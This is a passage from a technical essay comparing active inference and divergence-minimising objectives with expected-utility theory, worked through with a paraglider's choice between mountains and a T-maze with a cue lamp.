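Suppose a stranger gives the woman at the station a hint that is seven times as likely if the train on platform 3 is the right one as it is if any other train is. Bayes' rule raises the probability of that train from one eighth to one half, just as deliberation with $\beta = \ln 7$ did. But the half is now her degree of belief that this train goes to her town, whereas in the theory of limited deliberation it is how often she boards the right train. If she has nothing else to go on after the hint, she should board the train on platform 3 every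 time, since each of the others has only a one in fourteen chance of being right.

The formula also plays a different role in each theory. Variational free energy measures error, and Gottwald and Braun observe that many other measures have the same minimum. Using one of them instead would give the same Bayesian answer, as long as $q$ could take any form. In the theory of limited deliberation, the formula is an empirical claim about the resources deliberation uses, because replacing the KL divergence with another measure of those resources generally changes the predicted choices.

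The two can still occur in the same problem. Gottwald and Braun (2019) rewrite Bayes' rule as a decision with limited resources, where the utility of a hypothesis is the average log-likelihood per observation and $\beta$ is the number of observations. Data then replace time as the limited resource, and someone with few observations stays close to the prior. Active inference extends variational free energy from perception to the choice of actions.

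## A paraglider's choice: matching a distribution compared with maximising expected utility

A paraglider must choose which of two steep mountains to climb. Mountain 1 is 1 kilometre high, mountain 2 is 1.5 kilometres high, and a chasm lies between them. If she sets out for mountain 1, she reaches the top with probability 0.6 and ends up in the chasm with probability 0.4. For mountain 2, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. Her reward is the height she takes off from, so the chasm has a reward of 0. In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) uses this example to challenge the claim by some supporters of active inference that their theory contains expected-utility theory as a special case.

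When an active inference agent can see the state of the world, its planning reduces to the divergence objective, applied to the distribution over states that each action produces. Kuhn makes the target proportional to the exponential of the reward, with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference over the three states. The exponentials are 2.72, 4.48 and 1, so the target gives mountain 1 a probability of 0.33, mountain 2 a probability of 0.55 and the chasm 0.12. The divergence of any distribution $p$ from this target is

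$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*) = \ln Z - \mathbb{E}_p[R] - H(p)$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $\ln Z = \ln 8.20 = 2.104$. Both climbs have an expected reward of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.673, so both have a divergence of 0.831 and the agent is indifferent. Kuhn's appendix leaves out $\ln Z$, which is the same for both actions, and arrives at about −1.27 for each. Adding 2.10 gives 0.83.

An expected-utility maximiser usually prefers one of the two climbs. Kuhn raises the reward to a power $c$ to get the utility. With the square root, the first climb has an expected utility of 0.60 and the second 0.49, so a cautious paraglider takes the safer mountain. With the square, the second climb has the higher expected utility, 0.90 compared with 0.60.

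The tie comes from Kuhn's choice of target. If we exponentiate the square root of the reward instead, the divergences are 0.690 for the first climb and 0.800 for the second, so the agent also takes the safer mountain. With the squared reward, the divergences are 1.308 and 1.008, so the agent takes the higher mountain. Because the two climbs happen to have the same entropy, the divergence ranks them in the same order as expected utility for all three targets.

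The example also bears on the claim in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) that active inference agents are risk-averse because they avoid options that can lead to a large loss, even when the expected payoff is neutral. The paper acknowledges that reward maximisers behave the same way if their reward function is tuned. With Kuhn's kind of target, however, the agent ranks options by expected reward plus entropy, so it would score a fair coin flip for 10 or 0 at 5.69 and choose it over a sure 5. Different meanings of "risk" may add to the confusion. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) uses the word for divergence from the preferred distribution, whereas economists use it for variability. An agent can therefore reduce its divergence from the preferred distribution by choosing a more variable option.

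### A lottery better than its best outcome

Now suppose a cable car can take the paraglider to any of the three places with certainty. If she goes to mountain 2, the divergence is $-\ln 0.547 = 0.604$. If she chooses her destination at random with the target's probabilities, the divergence is 0, the lowest possible value. But she then ends up in the chasm 12 per cent of the time, and her expected reward falls from 1.5 to 1.15.

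No expected-utility maximiser would choose this lottery. Its expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, so it cannot exceed the utility of the best outcome. This holds for any utility function, however steep, so none can reproduce the preference for drawing lots.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit expected utility if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity that its comparisons never run in a circle. Any agent that ranks lotteries by a single number satisfies both. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the ranking when probabilities change slightly, and the divergence satisfies this too as long as every state has positive probability under the target. The fourth axiom, *independence*, fails. It requires that if an agent prefers $L$ to $M$, it must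 also prefer $L$ to $M$ when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery $N$:

$$L \succ M \quad \Rightarrow \quad qL + (1-q)N \;\succ\; qM + (1-q)N \qquad (0 < q \le 1)$$

The paraglider prefers mountain 2, which has a divergence of 0.604, to the chasm, which has a divergence of 2.104. If $N$ is also mountain 2 and $q$ is 0.1, independence requires her to prefer the certainty of mountain 2 to a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of mountain 2 and a 10 per cent chance of the chasm. But the lottery has a divergence of 0.429, so she prefers it. If mountain 2 and the chasm were the only places she could reach, she would want an 18 per cent chance of the chasm.

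Philosophers often defend the axioms by arguing that an agent that violates them is disposed to make a sequence of choices that is certain to leave it worse off than it could have been. Schwarz describes this argument in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* and asks whether an argument of this kind can support expected utility as a general rule of decision.

The paraglider seems easy to exploit. She has a ticket to mountain 2 and pays a small fee to exchange it for the 90–10 lottery. If she draws the chasm, she pays a second fee to go to mountain 2 instead. She reaches mountain 2 either way, but with less money than if she had kept her ticket.

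This works only if she recalculates the divergence after the draw, considering only where she will end up. An agent whose target covers whole trajectories, including fees and exchanges, has no reason to abandon its plan halfway. The divergence between two distributions over trajectories is a sum of one expected term per step, so whatever the agent planned to do after drawing the chasm is still its best choice when it draws the chasm. It may still draw lots, and so violate independence.

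### Whose randomness counts

The agent gains from randomness because the entropy in the divergence covers everything that affects the final state, including loose rock on the mountain. The uniform reference gives each state a probability of one third whatever the paraglider does, so an action with an unpredictable result is closer to it than one with a certain result. The divergence is 1.104 for taking the cable car to mountain 1 and 0.831 for climbing it with a 40 per cent chance of ending up in the chasm, so the cable car ranks as the worse choice.

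Putting the real dynamics into the reference removes this effect. The dynamics cancel, as they did in the repair that made the gambling agent risk-neutral, so the only penalty left is for departing from the default policy. If that policy treats all actions alike, the agent ranks single actions by expected reward. Both of Kuhn's climbs score 0.6, the cable car to mountain 1 scores 1 and the one to mountain 2 scores 1.5. Loose rock adds nothing to a climb's score. If we replace the reward with a utility, the agent ranks actions by expected utility, and the ranking satisfies independence.

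But the agent still gains from randomising its own actions. Given three cable cars and a uniform default, it takes the one into the chasm 12 per cent of the time, as before. The value of a random choice between the two mountains now depends on who randomises. If the operator tosses a coin, the paraglider gets an expected reward of 1.25. If she picks a mountain at random herself, she has the same chances of the same outcomes but scores $\ln 2$, or 0.69, higher. Expected-utility theory would value the two cases equally, because it values a lottery only by its outcomes and their probabilities.

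A higher $\beta$ weakens both kinds of preference for randomness. With $\beta = 5$, the paraglider with three cable cars goes to mountain 2 92 per cent of the time and into the chasm about one time in 2,000.

### Matching the target or aiming for its peak

An agent could also use the same target without trying to match it. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, contrast the divergence objective with what they call the *evidence objective*, which is to maximise the average log probability of what happens under the target. The two differ by the entropy of the realised distribution:

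$$\mathbb{E}_p[\ln p^*] = -\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*) - H(p)$$

With a uniform reference, $\ln p^*$ is $\beta$ times the utility, plus a constant, so maximising the evidence objective is the same as maximising expected utility. The table compares the paraglider's options under Kuhn's target.

| Option | Expected reward | Entropy | Divergence (smaller is better) | Average log target (larger is better) |
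|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of Kuhn's climbs | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.831 | −1.504 |
| Mountain 1 for certain | 1.00 | 0 | 1.104 | −1.104 |
| Mountain 2 for certain | 1.50 | 0 | 0.604 | −0.604 |
| Coin toss between the mountains | 1.25 | 0.693 | 0.161 | −0.854 |
| Lottery matching the target | 1.15 | 0.953 | 0 | −0.953 |

In a simulation, Millidge and colleagues used a target distribution with two humps, one centred on 1 and the other, narrower and taller, on 4, and let an agent adjust its own two-humped distribution. The agent's distribution shrank to a sharp spike at the target's highest point under the evidence objective, but matched the target almost exactly under the divergence objective. If the target has a single sharp peak, the two objectives coincide.

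They also coincide when the agent cannot change the entropy. Hafner and colleagues note that this happens if the environment is deterministic or equally noisy everywhere, and that matching the target then reduces to seeking the inputs most probable under it. But the agent's own choices must also add no randomness. The maze from earlier was deterministic, and the agent that matched its target still turned right 60 per cent of the time.

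Millidge and colleagues classify Todorov's and Kappen's methods as divergence objectives. They classify control as inference as an evidence objective, because one can derive it as a lower bound on the evidence. Their proof bounds the log probability of the desired observations, which differs slightly from the average log probability in their definition. The only entropy term in control as inference is over actions, as was the case when the reference included the real dynamics.

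Millidge and colleagues are mainly interested in exploration, since an agent that values varied observations also has a reason to seek informative ones. But they also discuss a well-known oddity in human choices. When one option pays off 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time, people often choose the second on about a tenth of trials, although always choosing the first would earn more. Psychologists call this *probability matching*. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the divergence objective explains it, and write that minimising a divergence produces exactly this behaviour.

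The divergence objective can produce probability matching, but only with a suitable target. Someone who chooses the better option on 90 per cent of trials wins 82 per cent of the time, so if the target covers only winning and not winning, it must give winning a probability of exactly 0.82. With a target of 0.9 or more, the agent would always choose the better option. If the target covers actions and includes the real odds, the agent matches probabilities only when $\beta$ is 2.75, for a reward of 1 per win. Conditioning on success is a better candidate because it needs no tuning. Among people who choose at random and win, exactly 90 per cent chose the better option, so an agent that copies winners matches the probabilities.

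### Making the world cheap to describe

Information theory offers another way to understand the evidence objective. Someone who has to record where the paraglider ends up each day can save space by using short codes for common places. The best code for a given distribution uses $-\log_2 q$ bits for a place with probability $q$. A code designed for the paraglider's target uses 0.87 bits for mountain 2, 1.59 for mountain 1 and 3.04 for the chasm. (Fractions of a bit make sense as averages over many records.)

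John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) proposes in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* that optimising something means shortening its description in a fixed code. In his example, the code gives short descriptions to worlds that contain a house and long ones to worlds that contain piles of lumber, so a builder shortens the description of the world by turning lumber into a house. The average length is $-\mathbb{E}_p[\log_2 p^*]$, which is the evidence objective in bits with the sign reversed. The paraglider minimises it by choosing mountain 2 every time, which gives an average of 0.87 bits, while the lottery that matches the target averages 1.37 bits.

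The average length also equals the entropy of what happens plus its divergence from the target. On johnswentworth's reading, an expected-utility maximiser therefore makes the world both more predictable and more like the target. Millidge and colleagues similarly describe the evidence objective as keeping possible futures narrow. Suppose the only two possible places are equally high mountains. Going to one of them takes 1 bit, all of it divergence, and tossing a coin to choose between them takes 1 bit, all of it entropy. The agent is indifferent, as it would be under expected utility, so it doesn't value predictability for its own sake, although both descriptions are easy to misread that way.

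If the entropy is fixed, only the divergence can vary, so maximising expected utility is the same as matching the target. johnswentworth shows that we can always fix the entropy by adding variables to the description. Suppose each day's record includes whether the routes up mountains 1 and 2 were each passable, even on days when the paraglider took neither, and that the target is uniform over these extra entries. Every option now has the same entropy, 1.346. The divergence is 1.544 for either of Kuhn's climbs, 1.144 for mountain 1 by cable car and 0.644 for mountain 2. Each extra unit of expected reward lowers the divergence by one unit, so the agent always goes to mountain 2.

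The record must also include the result of any coin the paraglider tosses, even on days when she ignores it. Otherwise she can again reduce the divergence by randomising. Which chance events count as part of the trajectory can therefore affect whether an agent with a given target appears to maximise expected utility or to like lotteries.

The two objectives still differ if utility has no upper limit, as it might for someone who always wants more paperclips. Daniel Kokotajlo asked about this case in the discussion below the post. In this case, the exponentials sum to infinity, so no target distribution exists and every description is infinitely long. johnswentworth replied that the differences between the lengths can still be finite. A maximiser needs only these differences to compare two options, whereas matching a distribution requires a target.

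### Kuhn's bridge from limited deliberation

Kuhn's main result is that an expected-utility maximiser with limited deliberation acts exactly like an active inference agent in fully observed problems. He starts from the free energy of bounded rationality, with the sign that makes larger values better, and applies it to the states that follow each action $a$. Call it $F(a)$, and let $P(s \mid a)$ be the probabilities of those states before the agent deliberates and $Q(s \mid a)$ the probabilities afterwards. As with the trains, the best $Q$ is the exponential one:

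$$P^*(s \mid a) = \frac{P(s \mid a)\, e^{\beta U(s)}}{Z(a)}, \qquad Z(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, e^{\beta U(s)}$$

Kuhn takes this distribution as the agent's target and assumes, as in active inference, that the target does not depend on the action. He solves the formula for $U$ and substitutes the result into $F$. Maximising $F$ is then equivalent to minimising the divergence of $Q(s \mid a)$ from $P^*(s)$.

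Without that assumption, the substitution gives

$$\beta F(a) = \ln Z(a) - \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot \mid a) \,\|\, P^*(\cdot \mid a)\big)$$

In his appendix, Kuhn leaves out $\ln P(s \mid a)$ when he solves for the utility and leaves it out again in the last line, so the two errors cancel. He also treats $\ln Z$ as a constant, but it depends on the action because $P(s \mid a)$ does.

With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives the paraglider's first climb a target of 0.80 for mountain 1 and 0.20 for the chasm, and the second climb a target of 0.75 for mountain 2 and 0.25 for the chasm. The first target gives zero probability to mountain 2 and the second gives zero to mountain 1, so no single distribution can replace both. The paraglider's choice depends on which terms we keep.

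| What the agent compares | Climb 1 | Climb 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F$, with $Q$ free to depart from the real odds (larger is better) | 0.709 | 0.872 | Mountain 2 |
| $F$, with $Q$ equal to the real odds (larger is better) | 0.600 | 0.600 | Indifferent |
| Divergence of the real odds from each climb's own target (smaller is better) | 0.109 | 0.272 | Mountain 1 |
| Divergence of the real odds from Kuhn's single target (smaller is better) | 0.831 | 0.831 | Indifferent |

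The agent in the first row plans as though it could improve its luck, like the optimist in the gamble. The agent in the third row chooses the safer mountain because it drops $\ln Z(a)$ without making the target independent of the action. The second and fourth rows agree here only because the two climbs have the same entropy. The second method gives the cable car to mountain 1 a value of 1, which is better than either climb, but the fourth gives it 1.104, which is worse than both.

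Kuhn's equivalence does hold if the reference is the same for every action, such as a uniform distribution over the three places. $Z$ is then a constant, and the result is the identity that connects divergence and expected utility. But the information cost then measures how far the action moves the outcome away from the default, and no longer measures deliberation. Taking the cable car to mountain 2 has an information cost of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, even if the paraglider boards it without thinking.

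*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* also points out that bounded rationality keeps the utility and the reference separate, so an agent can improve its reference through experience, for example by forming useful habits. Active inference combines the two in one fixed distribution, so the agent cannot adjust one without the other.

Kuhn adds that the two accounts lead to the same behaviour only if the utility is a positive affine transformation of the reward, meaning the reward times a positive number plus a constant. Even this is not enough, because the divergence objective depends on the scale of the utility, whereas doubling the utilities never changes an expected-utility maximiser's choice. With Kuhn's original target, the paraglider prefers the risky climb of mountain 1 to the cable car there. If we double all the rewards before exponentiating, the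 cable car scores 2 and the climb 1.87, so she takes the cable car.

He also notes that active inference could match any utility function if each agent were allowed its own, but he doubts that this fits the theory's aim of deriving behaviour from physics. His doubt concerns how supporters want to justify the target distribution, since any positive distribution can mathematically serve as the target.

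### Caring about the distribution itself

Wanting a particular mixture of destinations is ordinary over a hundred flights, even though drawing lots for a single flight seems perverse when one possible destination is a chasm. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study goals of this kind in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. They describe behaviour by its *occupancy measure* $d(s,a)$, the share of time an agent spends in each state taking each action. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises $\sum r(s,a)\, d(s,a)$, which is linear in $d$. They instead minimise any convex function $f(d)$, where convex means that a mixture of two behaviours never scores worse than the average of their separate scores.

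Many practical goals fit this description but not the linear one. An engineer may want a robot to explore, which means spreading its time over as many states as possible. A robot that learns by imitation has to visit each state about as often as its teacher does. Both are divergence objectives, with a uniform target for exploration and the teacher's visit frequencies as the target for imitation.

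Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some convex goals, no fixed reward on states and actions produces the same set of optimal behaviours. For any fixed reward, at least one best policy is deterministic, whereas a goal such as maximum entropy may require randomness. They therefore let the reward change. One algorithm, the cost player, sets rewards according to how the agent has spent its time so far, and another, the policy player, maximises the current rewards using ordinary reinforcement learning. The cost player resembles the imaginary adversary who charged a man for always taking the same route home.

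For the paraglider's divergence objective, the reward of a place is $\ln p^*(s) - \ln d(s)$, apart from a constant. Suppose she has gone to mountain 2 on 80 per cent of days and to each of the other places on 10 per cent. Mountain 1 now has a reward of 1.20, the chasm 0.20 and mountain 2 −0.38, so she should go to mountain 1 next. As her record approaches the target, the three rewards become equal. She then has no reason to choose one place over another, so freezing the rewards there would not keep her on target. Zahavy and colleagues prove that, if both players use suitable algorithms, the average of the policies over $K$ rounds converges to a solution, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{K}$.

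Covering many goals can lower expected return. In an example from *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent gets the highest return by staying where every state it visits gives a reward. The paper's objective adds $d(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}d(s)^2$ for each goal state, so each further visit to the same goal counts for less. An agent that maximises this objective spreads its visits over all the goals, even though this means passing through one state without a reward.

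These examples support objectives that are non-linear in frequencies, which is not quite the same as a non-linear attitude to the probabilities of a single event. If the paraglider wants variety over a hundred flights, she can assign a utility to the whole series based on its variety. An expected-utility maximiser could then plan 33 flights from mountain 1 and the rest from mountain 2 without choosing at random. For a single flight, she experiences only the place she ends up in, so preferring a lottery to its best outcome needs some other justification. People sometimes prefer a lottery because it is fair, but that reason involves other people's interests.

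Another justification comes from large populations. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, build on a proof that every problem of this kind is equivalent to a game among very many identical agents, where a state's reward depends on how the whole population behaves. If thousands of paragliders share the two mountains and the launch sites get crowded, each can maximise an ordinary expected reward while the population spreads out. On this reading, the target distribution describes the population's equilibrium, so no individual has to prefer a lottery to a certainty.

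Non-linear objectives also make planning and interpretation harder. The standard Bellman equations no longer apply, because the value of visiting a state depends on how often the agent visits it at other times. Çelikok and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour with a ship's captain who values port A at 10, port B at 5 and port C at 1, with a penalty of 100 for entering shark-filled waters. The best route leads straight to port A, but the captain is under heavy mental strain and likely to make mistakes, so he takes a safer route to port B. The usual method of inferring rewards assumes that he maximises expected reward, so it rules out his true rewards, however many voyages the observer records.

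## A maze with a hidden reward: preferences over observations and the value of information

A player stands in the middle of a T-shaped maze. One of the two top arms pays her $1,000 for every time step she spends in it, and the other costs her $1,000. She doesn't know which arm pays, and the two possibilities are equally likely. A lamp at the bottom of the maze shines blue if the left arm pays and green if the right arm does. She has two moves, and with each she can go to the middle, the lamp or either arm.

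She could look at the lamp first and then go to the paying arm, which earns her $1,000 for certain. Or she could guess an arm first. If she is right, she stays there and earns $2,000. If she is wrong, she crosses to the other arm and ends up with nothing. Both plans earn $1,000 on average. This version of the maze comes from *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, which argues that active inference explains why people look at the lamp and that reward maximisation does not. (The paper lists three equally likely payoffs for guessing, $2,000, $1,000 and nothing, but its rules allow only the first and the last.)

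### Two ways to split expected free energy

Active inference agents plan by minimising *expected free energy*. Let $q(s,o \mid \pi)$ be the agent's prediction of the hidden states $s$ and observations $o$ that will follow from a plan $\pi$, and let the target $p^*(s,o)$ cover the same pairs. Expected free energy is

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(s,o \mid \pi)}\big[\ln q(s \mid \pi) - \ln p^*(s,o)\big]$$

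and smaller values are better. This is nearly the KL divergence of the prediction from the target. The full divergence would start with $\ln q(s,o \mid \pi)$, whereas $G$ leaves out how unpredictable the observations are once the state is known.

Preferences can enter the target in two ways. If they concern states, the target is $p^*(s)$ multiplied by $p(o \mid s)$, the real probability of each observation in each state. Substituting this gives

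$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s \mid \pi) \,\|\, p^*(s)\big)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H(p(o \mid s))\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

*Risk* is the divergence of the predicted states from the preferred ones. *Ambiguity* is the average entropy of the observations when the state is known.

If preferences concern observations, the target is $p^*(o)$ multiplied by $q(s \mid o, \pi)$, which is what the agent would believe about the state after observing $o$. Then

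$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\big[\ln p^*(o)\big] - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s \mid o, \pi) \,\|\, q(s \mid \pi)\big)\Big]}_{\text{information gain}}$$

The first term is the negative expected log preference. *Information gain* measures how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs, and the minus sign makes a larger gain desirable.

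Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, show that the second version also splits into risk and ambiguity, as long as the risk compares observations instead of states. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{q(s \mid o, \pi)}{q(s \mid \pi)} = \frac{p(o \mid s)}{q(o \mid \pi)}$$

so the information gain is the average of $\ln p(o \mid s) - \ln q(o \mid \pi)$. Putting this into the formula and regrouping the terms gives

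$$G(\pi) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(o \mid \pi) \,\|\, p^*(o)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H(p(o \mid s))\big]$$

To give the player a target, let $1,000 be one unit of utility and set $\beta = 1$. She can make seven observations: the middle, a blue lamp, a green lamp, and a gain or a loss in either arm. With a uniform reference over these, the exponentials of their utilities add up to 9.17, so the log probability of each observation is its utility minus 2.22. Suppose the lamp shows the wrong colour one time in ten. One look at it then gives an information gain of 0.37, so $G$ is 2.22 − 0.37 = 1.85. Splitting $G$ into risk and ambiguity instead gives 1.52 + 0.33, the same total.

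### What each plan scores

The table applies both splits of $G$ to complete plans, with a lamp that is always correct. $G$ equals the second numeric column minus the third, or equivalently the fourth plus the fifth.

| Plan | Expected utility | Expected log preference, sign reversed | Information gain | Risk over observations | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, then the paying arm | 1 | 3.43 | 0.69 | 2.74 | 0 |
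| Guess, then the paying arm | 1 | 3.43 | 0.69 | 2.74 | 0 |
| Guess, with no way out of the arm | 0 | 4.43 | 0.69 | 3.74 | 0 |
| Lamp, then back to the middle | 0 | 4.43 | 0.69 | 3.74 | 0 |
| Middle both times | 0 | 4.43 | 0 | 4.43 | 0 |

The lamp-first and guess-first plans tie. They have the same expected utility and the same information gain, since the player learns which arm holds the reward under either plan. If her preferences concern states, the plans also tie, with $G$ equal to 2.95 for both.

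These plans let the second move depend on what the player has seen. A fixed sequence such as "lamp, then left" has an expected utility of 0, because she goes left whatever the colour. Its $G$ of 3.74 is the same as that of "left, then left". A planner that considers only fixed sequences and scores each as a whole therefore does not favour starting with the lamp.

### Does reward maximisation miss the cue?

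*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* describes three simulated agents in this maze. The active inference agent goes to the lamp and then collects $1,000. For the reward maximiser, every first move has an expected reward of zero, so it picks one at random and stays in the middle a quarter of the time. A third agent, which maximises reward plus information gain, always leaves the middle but has no preference between guessing an arm and going to the lamp. According to the paper, the active inference agent avoids the arms because they might bring a loss, and avoids the middle because it is more ambiguous than the lamp.

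Neither explanation follows from the definition of expected free energy. In the middle, the player observes only her location. This gives her no information about the reward, but it is perfectly predictable, so its ambiguity is zero. The possible loss doesn't count against guessing either, because $G$ contains the average log preference, in which an equal gain and loss cancel. The reward maximiser does badly because it looks only one move ahead. If it compared complete plans, it would find an expected utility of 1 for looking or guessing first and 0 for waiting in the middle and then guessing, so it would never wait first.

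Kuhn defends expected utility, also by comparing complete plans. He first considers a version of the maze in which the player cannot leave an arm after entering it. Sajid and colleagues had concluded that an expected-utility agent in this version is indifferent between going to the cue and staying in the middle. Kuhn assigns a reward of 1 to ending in the right arm and −1 to ending in the wrong one. Guessing then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, whereas going to the cue first has a utility of 1. An expected-utility maximiser therefore goes to the cue first, even though it places no value on information as such.

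In the version that lets the player correct a wrong guess, Kuhn sets her utility to her total reward raised to the power $c$, as he did for the paraglider. Guessing is worth $0.5 \times 2^c$ and looking is worth 1. With a square-root utility ($c = 0.5$), guessing is worth 0.71, so she looks, as she would with any strictly concave utility. She is indifferent when $c = 1$ and guesses when $c$ is above 1.

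The active inference paper had anticipated part of this reply. It concedes that a reward maximiser would also choose the lamp if the designer scored the loss at −1,001 instead of −1,000 and charged $1 for staying in the middle. But it argues that nothing determines whether the right number is −1,001 or −1,005, and that tuning rewards by hand is impractical in complicated environments. Kuhn answers that applying a utility function to rewards is well studied and principled, unlike adding an arbitrary bonus. His answer is convincing for this maze, because the active inference agent needs the same adjustment. It is indifferent when gains and losses are equal, and prefers the lamp only if its target penalises the loss more than it rewards the gain.

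### Information as a means and as an end

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves the best plan. If the player can't leave an arm, her best plan has an expected utility of 0 without the lamp and 1 with it, so the lamp is worth 1. If she can leave the arms and is neutral about risk, guessing is as good as using the lamp, so the lamp is worth nothing.

Expected free energy adds a reward for information, whether or not the information is useful. In the table, a player who looks at the lamp and then returns to the middle gains nothing from looking, but her plan scores 0.69 better than staying in the middle both times. She would accept a loss of up to 0.69 units of utility to find out which arm holds the reward, even if both arms were closed.

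This can be an advantage for an agent that doesn't know what it will need to know later, and *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* argues that it removes the need for a hand-made exploration bonus. But how much reward a piece of information is worth still depends on how the designer scales the target. Knowing which of two equally likely arms pays is worth 69 cents if each dollar adds 1 to the log preference, as in the paper's simulation, and $693 if every thousand dollars adds 1, as in the table.

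The reward for useless information also depends on what the preferences are about. If they are about states, and all neutral states are equally good, one look at the lamp and one step in the middle each score 1.63. The scores are equal because the state includes which arm holds the reward, so the player's uncertainty about it counts as variety wherever she stands.

An agent can seek information purely as a means if its target covers whole trajectories and its reference contains the real dynamics, as in the repaired version of the gamble. Suppose the player can't leave an arm, the default picks each of the four moves equally often, and $\beta = 5$. Going to the lamp first, with one move left afterwards, is worth 0.73, and every other first move is worth 0, so she goes to the lamp first 93 per cent of the time. If both arms were closed, she would have no reason to prefer the lamp.

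### Where the information term comes from

Active inference already uses variational free energy for perception, and its supporters often present expected free energy as the same quantity extended into the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute this. They argue that a real extension should have two properties of the original. It should measure the divergence between the agent's beliefs after an observation and its model, and it should be an upper bound on how surprising the observations are. They call the quantity that meets both conditions the *free energy of the future*:

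$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(s,o \mid \pi)}\big[\ln q(s \mid o, \pi) - \ln p^*(s,o)\big]$$

The only difference from $G$ is that the first term contains the beliefs the agent will have after the observation, instead of those it has beforehand. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

$$G(\pi) = \mathrm{FEF}(\pi) - \text{information gain}$$

Since information gain is never negative, $G$ falls below the expected surprise when the agent's beliefs are accurate. Making $G$ smaller can then move it further from the quantity that organisms minimise according to the theory. Millidge and colleagues conclude that curiosity doesn't follow from minimising free energy over future events. It appears in $G$ because the definition subtracts the information gain. They don't question whether curiosity is useful.

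They also argue that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would avoid information. This holds here when preferences concern states: a look at the lamp scores 2.32 and a step spent in the middle scores 1.63, so the player would avoid the lamp. If preferences concern observations alone, the term $\ln q(s \mid o, \pi)$ cancels and only the expected log preference remains. Both options then score 2.22, so she is indifferent to information.

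*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* instead derives expected free energy from physics. It assumes that a sufficiently detailed description of the environment determines everything the agent observes and does. Two terms then cancel, and the negative log probability of a course of action equals its expected free energy. But if the state determines the observation, ambiguity is always zero, so the derivation does not support the ambiguity term, which is supposed to make agents seek clear observations. The distribution it interprets as preferences is also the probability of events before the agent's next actions are known. As in the earlier cases where one distribution serves as both preference and prediction, the distribution describes how the agent typically behaves but does not give it a reason to behave that way.

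#### The free energy of the expected future

Millidge and colleagues propose to start instead from the full divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires:

$$\mathrm{FEEF}(\pi) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(s,o \mid \pi) \,\|\, p^*(s,o)\big)$$

They call this the *free energy of the expected future*. It applies the divergence objective to states and observations together. It requires an accurate model for predictions and a copy biased towards what the agent wants, so that the agent's preferences don't distort its forecasts. Once an observation has arrived, the formula reduces to variational free energy, so an agent could use one objective for both perception and planning. Kuhn finds that starting from limited deliberation leads to this objective, rather than to expected free energy, when part of the state is hidden.

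The new objective contains the same information gain as $G$. It equals $G$ minus ambiguity, so it also favours states where observations are hard to predict. Millidge and colleagues describe this as an additional incentive to explore. The next table shows its effect on a single look at each of four things, given the player's preferences over observations.

| What the player sees | Information gain | Ambiguity | Expected free energy | Free energy of the expected future |
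|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp that is always right | 0.69 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| A lamp that is right nine times in ten | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.85 | 1.52 |
| A lamp that changes colour at random | 0 | 0.69 | 2.22 | 1.52 |
| No lamp | 0 | 0 | 2.22 | 2.22 |

Expected free energy ranks the lamps by how much they reveal. The free energy of the expected future is the same for all three, so the player would watch random flashes as readily as a lamp that shows where the money is. With this target, $q(s \mid o, \pi)$ appears in both the prediction and the target and cancels, leaving only the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones. That divergence is the same for all three lamps because each is blue half the time and green half the time. The agent therefore values varied observations, and gains information only when they happen to be informative.

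#### Planning as ordinary inference

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, keep expected free energy but change how an agent minimises it. Earlier programs mostly list the possible plans or search through a tree of them. Nuijten and his colleagues instead multiply the agent's model by its preferences over states and by extra factors that they call *epistemic priors*. Leaving aside what the agent might learn about how its world works, two of these are needed:

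$$\tilde p(\pi) \propto e^{H[q(s \mid \pi)]}, \qquad \tilde p(s) \propto e^{-H[q(o \mid s)]}$$

The first gives more weight to plans that lead to varied states, and the second to states with predictable observations. When the agent takes the negative logarithm of the enlarged model, as variational free energy requires, the first factor completes the risk term and the second becomes the ambiguity. The result is

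$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q(\pi)}\big[G(\pi)\big] + \text{complexity} + \text{constant}$$

where *complexity* is the divergence of the agent's final beliefs from its original model, and smaller values of $F$ are better. The best probability for a plan is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by $e^{-G(\pi) - C(\pi)}$, where $C(\pi)$ is the plan's own complexity. A third factor, for learning about the world, rewards observations that reveal the model's parameters.

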